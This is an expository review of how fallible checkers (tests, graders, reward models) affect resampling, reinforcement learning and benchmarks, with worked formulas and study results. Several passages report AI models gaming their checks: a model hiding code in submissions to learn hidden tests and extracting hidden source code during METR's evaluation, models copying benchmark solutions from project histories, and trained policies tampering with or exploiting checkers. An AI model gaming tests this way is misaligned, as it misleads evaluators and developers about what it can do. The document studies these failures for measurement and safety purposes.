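Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model with unlimited attempts can match a strong model's first attempt. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the checker and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as a proxy for correctness. For each model they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then measured how many programs that passed the original tests also passed the larger suite.

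That share is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited attempts. It was lower for weaker models, and for many of them it was below what GPT-4o, a strong OpenAI model of the time, achieved in a single attempt, so no number of extra attempts would have let them catch up.

The larger suites contain errors too. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. The main cause of these failures was a bug in how the suite compared large numbers.

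They then penalized wrong answers. A correct program scored 1, giving up scored 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests incurred a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested, even though making more attempts carried no penalty.

This is surprising at first, since each attempt on a given task is as likely to succeed as the last. The explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty, so the tasks still open after several failures are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It gets 58% of tasks right 87% of the time and the other 42% right only 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, these figures give:

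| Attempt | Tasks still open | Share of open tasks that are hard | Correct programs returned | Wrong programs returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 42% | 559 | 110 |
| 2 | 331 | 83% | 85 | 61 |
| 3 | 184 | 97% | 28 | 39 |

By the third attempt, the solver returns more wrong programs than correct ones. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the solver should stop after two attempts. If the penalty is more than about five times the reward, it shouldn't try at all.

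Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the original tests. The share that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models.

A stronger model can have a higher ceiling even if a larger share of its wrong programs pass the tests. A model that is right 85% of the time has a ceiling of about 95% if 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a model that is right 10% of the time has a ceiling of about 88% if 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. The stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably subtler, so the tests miss more of them, and a better model gains less than the formula predicts when F, the share of wrong programs that pass, is held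 fixed.

### Pass marks and coverage

When a checker gives scores, its error rates depend on the pass mark. Raising the mark lowers both T and F, and plotting one against the other for every pass mark gives the checker's error curve, usually called the ROC curve. A higher mark raises the ceiling if it rejects a larger proportion of the wrong answers than of the correct ones, but the solver then needs more samples.

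A strict pass mark can do harm when there are few samples. In one of Iyengar's experiments, a language model scored an agent's attempts to fix real software bugs. With a single attempt per bug, a pass mark of 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes when there were no other attempts to use instead. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a small labelled trial, chose no checker for one attempt, a lenient mark for two and a stricter one for four or more.

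Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, work out how the error curve combines with coverage. They limit how far the solver's answers may depart from the model's own. For each answer, they divide the solver's probability by the model's, and they require the average of this ratio over the solver's answers to be at most β. At β = 1, the solver must give each answer with the same probability as the model. If the model is right 10% of the time, the solver can be right every time only if β is at least 1/0.1 = 10. To meet a tighter limit, their solver sometimes returns an answer that failed the check.

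The table applies their formulas to p = 0.1, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1.

| Limit β | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy with the fallible checker | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 29% | 11 |
| 5 | 70% | 47% | 23 |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 20 | 100% | 50% | 50 |

The loss grows at first because loosening the limit helps a perfect solver more than a fallible one. The fallible solver stops improving at β = 1/s ≈ 5.6, and the loss levels off at β = 10. The final accuracy of 50% is the precision ceiling.

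Mukherjee and colleagues write the final loss in terms of J = T − F, as (1−p) · (1 − pJ/s), which equals one minus the precision ceiling. J alone isn't enough to rank checkers. A checker that accepts every correct answer and half the wrong ones has J = 0.5, and so does one that accepts half the correct answers and no wrong ones. At p = 0.1, the first has a precision ceiling of only 18%, while the second has a ceiling of 100%.

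In experiments with two Qwen3 models, the measured losses followed the predicted curves, which confirms the arithmetic. The method would be harder to use in practice because the solver has to know s, which Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge is usually unavailable.

### Asking the checker again

When the checker is a language model, its verdict on the same answer can vary from one call to the next. Taking the majority verdict over several calls works if the mistakes are independent, but a checker that wrongly accepts an answer once will often accept it again.

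Iyengar gives an example in which majority voting lowers the ceiling. The model is right 40% of the time. Of the correct answers, 90% pass every call and 10% never pass. Of the wrong answers, 60% are deceptive and pass three calls in four, and the other 40% pass one call in twenty. A single call therefore accepts 0.6 · 0.75 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 47% of the wrong answers. A majority vote over many calls accepts all the deceptive answers, which are 60% of the wrong ones, and still accepts 90% of the correct ones. The ceiling therefore falls from 0.561 to 0.500.

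If every correct answer instead passes 60% of the time, voting raises T from 0.6 to 1 and the ceiling from 0.460 to 0.526, even though it also makes the checker accept more wrong answers. Iyengar's general rule is that voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it increases F by a larger factor than it increases T.

The Nemotron recipe for olympiad proofs uses a stricter voting rule, which requires all 16 judgments to be favourable. If the calls on each answer are independent, this rule would raise the ceiling to 99% in the first example, because deceptive answers would pass all 16 calls only 1% of the time. In the second example, it would lower the ceiling to about 3%, because correct answers would almost never pass.

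Iyengar also analysed verdicts from eight language-model judges on two sets of questions. On MATH-500, taking a majority of nine calls instead of one, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. F therefore grew by the larger factor, but the share of problems solved changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer, so more votes couldn't remove those.

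On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, calling the checker nine times cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points with 64 samples per question. These results show that repeated checking can be wasteful. The large drop in the ceiling comes from a constructed example.

### Errors before the final check

A checker's mistakes matter less if it only guides the search and an exact checker verifies the final answer. When AlphaProof's estimate of how many steps a proof still needs is wrong, the search takes longer, but Lean still checks the finished proof.

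Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, prove a similar result for image generators that start from random noise and remove it in stages. Their method can also add noise back, and it uses a fallible score to guide these moves. Only the finished image gets an exact reward. In the long run, each finished image appears in proportion to the generator's probability for it times its exact reward, however inaccurate the intermediate scores are, though inaccurate scores can slow the process. The theorem requires the noise-adding steps to match the noise-removing steps, and a mismatch can distort the proportions.

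### Software tests that reject correct programs

False positives determine the ceiling when T is close to 1, but tests can also reject correct programs.

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of a bug or missing feature, changes the code, and succeeds if the changed code passes tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

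OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the set.

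In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For one problem, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a valid solution that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests covered features missing from the description. One description covered a single fix to a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three separate issues.

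A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's history.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then retracted the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

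The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed some by correctly guessing what an unclear task required, but it may have passed others by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

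The second audit also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agents named this as the main flaw in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The first audit was poorly suited to finding this flaw because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. A benchmark's users have more reason to complain when its tests reject good work than when they accept bad work, so false positives are probably easier to miss.

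### Scoring a model that cheats

A capable agent can look for a way to pass the tests without solving the task, so F depends on both the tests and what the agent tries. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

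METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

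The estimate depends mostly on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. It adds that METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, so the two higher figures are far beyond anything METR tested. Excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

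METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible way to estimate how often the model completes a task as asked. It may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. It may also overstate what the model can do, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success. To correct for this, METR would need to know the error rates of its check for cheating.

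## Training on a checker that makes mistakes

If a search stops on a wrong answer that passed the check, the user gets one bad answer, but rewarding that answer in training makes the model more likely to write others like it. The harm to training depends more on whether the checker's errors follow a pattern the model can learn than on how often they occur.

### Random errors flatten the reward

Suppose first that the errors are random, so that the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F don't depend on what else the answer contains. If the policy answers correctly with probability q, its expected reward is

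qT + (1 − q)F = F + (T − F)q.

The term F is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect how policies rank. Expected reward rises with the success rate at a slope of J = T − F, which statisticians call Youden's index. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, raising the success rate by 10 points raises the expected reward by 6 points instead of 10. A policy that is always right still has the highest expected reward.

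GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, then divides the difference by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. On a problem the model solves half the time, this gap is 2 with an exact checker and 1.22 with the noisy one. On a problem it solves one time in ten, the gaps are 3.33 and 1.25. The noisy checker therefore weakens the signal more on hard problems, where most of the answers it passes are wrong.

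### The phase transition at J = 0

Rad and colleagues treat training on a single problem as a continuous process with learning rate η, in which the success rate changes as

dq/dt = η · (J/σ) · q^2 · (1 − q)^2.

When q is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the success rate climbs towards 100% if J is positive and falls towards zero if J is negative. At J = 0, it only drifts. Rad and colleagues call the change at J = 0 a phase transition, and say that when J is positive, noise affects the "rate, not fate" of learning. They tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks while flipping the checker's verdicts at chosen rates. Accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

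A checker that rejects some correct answers can make training much slower. The share of wrong answers eventually shrinks like 1/t^2, where t is training time, if the checker accepts every correct answer, but only like 1/t if it rejects some. Reducing that share from 10% to 1% then multiplies the training time by about ten instead of three.

On a fixed budget, a run that learns slowly ends with a worse model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model in these experiments scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. The factor σ explains at least some of the gap between those last two scores. When a model is usually wrong, false acceptances affect more of its answers than false rejections do, so they add more noise.

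When training penalizes drift from the starting model, checker errors that would otherwise only slow learning can also lower the final success rate. If the errors are random, J/(βσ) replaces 1/(βσ) in Mroueh's formula for this kind of training. With T = 0.9, F = 0.3 and β = 2, a model that starts at 10% settles near 17%, however long training lasts. With a perfect checker, it would settle near 26%.

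Real models vary more than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards on 40% of the training questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on only 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows T and F can undo the distortion on average by replacing the reward r with

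(r − F)/(T − F).

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this correction. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, the reward is 1.17 for a pass and −0.5 for a fail. The average reward is then 0.9 · 1.17 − 0.1 · 0.5 = 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 · 1.17 − 0.7 · 0.5 = 0 for a wrong one.

The correction makes the average reward right but adds no information about individual answers. It subtracts a constant and multiplies by 1/J, so its main effect resembles a higher learning rate, although it also restores the reward's weight relative to a drift penalty. When J is small, the corrected rewards for a pass and a fail are far apart (they differ by 10 instead of 1 at J = 0.1), and the updates become erratic.

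GRPO's normalisation removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards, so it would cancel the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction at a point where normalisation can't undo it.

Another version of the method needs only T, the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer. It gives each accepted answer a weight of 1 − T and each rejected one −T. Correct answers then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −J, where J is T minus the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer. As long as J is positive, the update makes wrong answers less likely. To estimate T during training, a small language model rechecks a random sample of the rejected answers.

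Both versions assume that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the answer. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues saw gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points when they used real checkers. In another experiment, where the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, the second version failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

### Better scores from random rewards

If a checker accepts answers at random, T equals F, J is zero, and the model should learn nothing. But in 2025, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi, who recount the experiment, add that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

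Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, but one at 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and on balance the model becomes more likely to write what it already tends to write. Qwen tends to reason in a code-like style, which apparently helps it with mathematics, so writing that way more often raises its score.

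Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test problems during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and has found similar gains in strong models from other families.

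Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Whichever explanation is right, a rising benchmark score is weak evidence that a checker works unless the developer also trains a copy of the model on random rewards for comparison. The problem affects much of the field, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

If a test suite misses a bug, a program with that bug earns a reward of 1 on every attempt, just like a correct program, so longer training doesn't favour the correct one. Suppose a model starts out writing a correct program 10% of the time and a faulty one that passes 5% of the time. If training multiplies both rates by the same factor, as in Mroueh's idealised version of GRPO, the share of accepted programs that are wrong will stay at one third, as it was before training, even as acceptance approaches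 100%.

Accuracy can also fall if the checker's errors depend on a feature shared by answers to many problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and every answer that contains a certain word. A model writes 10% of its answers in a style that uses this word, and 5% of those are correct, compared with 20% of its other answers. F is about 12% and J is high, at 0.88. But answers in this style always earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.2 on average, so training moves the model to this style and its accuracy falls to 5%.

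In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and added one kind of error at a time. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 problems per step. The table gives the share of single attempts at 500 new problems that were correct.

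| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
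| Accepts any answer that names a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the three main outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. They class the effects of random errors and systematic rejections as delays. However, OLMo's 80.0% is well below 93.5%, and 500 steps are too few to tell whether it would have caught up.

When the checker accepted near misses, F rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then passed, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled. With the polite opening word, the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and put the word in front. With the name of the programming language, they wrote code they couldn't run and made up a result.

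That last checker accepted every correct answer, so T was 1 and J could never be negative. Accuracy still collapsed, even though the theory of random errors rules this out. The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but this checker passed one kind more often than the rest.

To find out which patterns are dangerous, the researchers measured the *conditional advantage* of a phrase, the average advantage that answers containing it would get from an exact checker. They then trained a separate copy of OLMo for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear. For example, two phrases had conditional advantages of −0.13 and −0.14,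 but training with the one that appeared in 12.8% of the model's initial answers ended with a reward of 0.02, while training with the one that appeared in 5.9% ended with 0.89.

A checker that made fewer mistakes could produce a worse model. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the checker made fewer mistakes than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models learned less. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

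Using the exact checker on every tenth step mostly turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. The three outcomes (delay, plateau and collapse) also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The errors were artificial and the experiments covered one arithmetic task, so the results show what can happen but not how often it does.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

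Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors in tests that developers use. MBPP has about three tests per task, and MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated ones. Zhang trained small Qwen coding models on the same 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in five others. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang had registered the main comparison in advance and set 1.5 percentage points as the largest loss that would count as harmless.

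On 292 new tasks, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained without them, with an upper bound of 0.75. But on training tasks that a preliminary audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. For the audit, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The audit took little compute and predicted well where training would reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

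Zhang examined 2,821 of these programs and judged about 48% to be actually wrong. Most of the others had failed because of time limits or defects in the extra tests.

The share of false positives among rewarded programs was high from the first steps and didn't grow. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other model families either, though the experiment with one of them was too small to rule out a moderate rise. The untrained models already wrote many of the same wrong programs.

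The small average effect offers limited reassurance because neither group had learned much. Training raised the pass rate on new MBPP tasks by 2.3 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 1.5 points would have erased more than half the gain. Zhang limits the claims to models of this size, short tasks and short runs.

### Why some errors spread

The two experiments' results are consistent because the checkers differed in what a model would have to learn to exploit them. In the arithmetic experiment, one habit passed the check on every problem, so every batch reinforced it. In the MBPP tests, each flaw was specific to one task, so a wrong program that passed one task's three tests was no help on the next. Even on the task with the most false positives, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different.

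Correct and faulty programs that pass also earn the same reward within a group, so GRPO does not directly favour the faulty ones. But in about 12% of the groups with any passes, every program that passed was a false positive. False positives were common enough to reinforce errors, although the model probably could not learn a general habit from them.

Some real checkers make errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the checker was a language model that accepted certain stock opening phrases. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of such a phrase. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers. They conclude that the harm from a checker's errors depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce one.

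Whether a model finds a way to exploit the checker depends on its earlier training. In one experiment where models could tamper with the checker, only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. When researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained tampering, two began tampering within 100 steps.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

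Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for reward hacking when a fixed checker accepts every correct answer. Let a be the share of answers that pass and h the share of those that are wrong, so that a(1 − h) of all answers are correct. Correctness falls while the reward rises when

a · dh/dt > (1 − h) · da/dt, with da/dt above zero.

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more answers. If the acceptance rate a rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong, h, rises from 30% to 45%, the reward rises by 10 points but correctness falls from 42% to 38.5%.

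Whether h grows depends on how the model's parameters connect the three kinds of answer. Let s_C, s_W and s_R be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues show that h grows exactly when

(s_W − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + h · |s_W − s_C|^2 > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. A shift towards a confident writing style, for example, might do both. The second term is never negative, and it grows with h if the directions stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself. In a small simulation, reward and correctness rose together when h started at 10%. When h started at 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and when h started at 50%, correctness fell throughout.

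Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to rewrite digits by given rules, with a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a wrong answer that would pass if copied, and the model's earlier training had included examples of such copying. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. They had designed the setup to encourage hacking, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

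Moya and colleagues prove that when a checker accepts wrong answers, the training record (the prompts, answers, verdicts and model parameters) looks the same as it would if every accepted answer were correct. No method that uses only this record is guaranteed to detect the errors, or to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. A person or model that recognises a wrong answer by reading it is using knowledge from outside the record.

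Moya and colleagues add such knowledge by auditing accepted answers. Their correction lowers the probability of the errors the audits find, but leaves out the part of that change that would affect how fast acceptance rises. To a first approximation, correct answers then rise by as much as accepted errors fall. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited about a quarter.

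### Degraded checkers compared with an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) measured the true reward of every answer during training. In the task, rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model explains a decision by citing the features that led to it. Because there are only 124,416 possible cases, a program can work out exactly which features matter.

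The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that are necessary, with recall, the share of necessary features that the model cites. If three features decide a case and the model cites those three plus five others, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, which gives a score of 0.55. A checker that tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision gives that answer a perfect score.

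The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several checkers. Its true score was 0.731 at the start.

| Checker used in training | Chance that it prefers the worse of two answers | Its own score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features enough? | 20.8% | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 13.2% | 0.974 | 0.692 |
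| Is the decision right? | 50.4% | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the second and third checkers, the model learned to cite more features than it needed. The last checker was the worst of the three at ranking answers but did the least damage. The model nearly always got the decision right, so it received full marks almost immediately and learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Using a language model as the checker did no measurable harm.

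Arunkumar and colleagues argue that a developer can predict the type of failure before training by measuring three things about the checker: how often it misranks answers, whether it scores them too high or too low, and how soon it gives everything full marks. This is more hopeful than Egashira and colleagues' finding that overall error rates don't predict the outcome. But the first two measurements require true scores for a set of test answers, and those scores are hard to get for the tasks where developers rely on imperfect checkers.

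The evidence for a loss is good, but its size is uncertain. In all ten further runs with the second checker, the true score ended below the one reached with the exact checker, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The size of the loss varied, and five preregistered attempts to explain the variation did not settle its cause. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested only small models on one kind of task.

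### Whether checkers weaken as the policy improves

A checker's error rates can change during training even if its code stays the same. The policy can move towards wrong answers that pass, as it did in the arithmetic experiment, where F rose to almost 1. A stronger model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

Gupta and Joshi's main evidence for the second effect, weakening, is the checker without an answer key that missed far more of a stronger model's errors than of a weaker model's. That comparison was made outside reinforcement learning. For checkers that use an answer key or tests, they call weakening a hypothesis and say nobody has measured it directly during training. Zhang's flat curves are evidence against weakening for short programs, at least over a few hundred steps.

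The checker's quality also matters. In a medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model graded answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria that a weak grader newly credited, the share that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong grader.

A grader's accuracy before training is only a rough guide to whether training on it will improve the policy. In one set of experiments, graders that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the grader's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward.

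## Rewards learned from examples and preferences

A grader that works from a list of criteria starts with a description of a good answer. For the letter to a tenant who is behind on rent, developers have no such description and must learn the whole reward from people's choices between letters. No later check corrects the reward, so any error in it carries over into the answer.

### Turning choices into scores

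A reward model is often a pretrained language model whose last layer, which normally predicts the next token, has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. As Liu and colleagues explain, developers usually fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

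P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers letter A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. If 73 out of 100 people prefer letter A, the best-fitting lead is log(73/27), or about 1.

Fitting means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, by maximising the sum of log P over all the pairs. For each pair, the training algorithm widens the gap between the scores of the chosen letter and the rejected one. The size of each adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so a pair it ranked wrongly by 1 point has about 15 times the effect of a pair it ranked correctly by 3.

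The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every letter for one prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data therefore can't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores. A letter that scores 4 for one prompt isn't necessarily better than a letter that scores 2 for another. No score marks a letter as good enough either, so a solver that stops at a pass mark needs another source for that mark.

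Maximising the score also exaggerates narrow majorities. If 60% of people prefer short letters, the fitted score for short letters is only about 0.4 higher than for long ones. But a policy that always picks the highest score will always write short letters, although 40% of people would rather have a long one.

### What accuracy on held-out pairs leaves open

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is the share in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score.

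A reward model's accuracy can be low even when its scores are right, because people's choices are noisy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, generated 300,000 noisy choices by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to known scores. The answer with the lower score won in 33.6% of them, so a reward model with exactly the right scores would have agreed with only 66.4%.

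A reward model with high accuracy can still make rare but serious errors. Suppose one letter in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model scores it above every good one. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a letter, so these errors lower held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a solver that samples 1,000 letters and returns the highest-scoring one will return a bad letter 63% of the time.

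### The square-root bound

Best-of-N samples N answers and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much this can magnify a reward model's error. Let e be the root-mean-square difference between predicted and true reward on answers sampled from the model without selection. The average error on the answer that best-of-N returns is then at most e · √N. For rewards between 0 and 1 and e = 0.05, the limit is 0.5 at N = 100.

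For each answer y, the proof compares the probability π(y) that the model writes y in one try with the probability π_N(y) that best-of-N returns y. Their ratio is w(y) = π_N(y)/π(y).

1. Best-of-N can return y only if y is among the N samples, which has a probability of at most N · π(y). So w(y) is at most N.
2. If Δ(y) is the size of the error on y, the average error on returned answers is the average of w · Δ over ordinary answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(average of w^2) · √(average of Δ^2), and the second factor is e.
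3. The average of w^2 over ordinary answers equals the average of w over returned answers, which is at most N by step 1. The whole expression is therefore at most e · √N.

Some patterns of error can come close to this limit. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of answers correctly but overrates the other 1% by 0.5 and ranks those above all the others. Then e is 0.05. Best-of-100 returns an overrated answer 63% of the time, for an average error of 0.32, and best-of-1,000 returns one almost every time.

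Errors spread evenly over all the answers do much less harm. If they follow a normal distribution with the same e of 0.05, the largest of 100 independent errors averages 0.125. A developer who knows e but not how the errors are distributed can't tell which case applies.

### Predicted reward rises while true reward falls

Measuring this effect with people is expensive, since every optimised answer needs new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimised against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

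They measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. For best-of-N, it is log N − (N−1)/N. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d),

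where α and β depend on the reward model. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration. Under best-of-N, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when N is about 1,400, fall to 1.16 at N = 60,000 and return to its starting value at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

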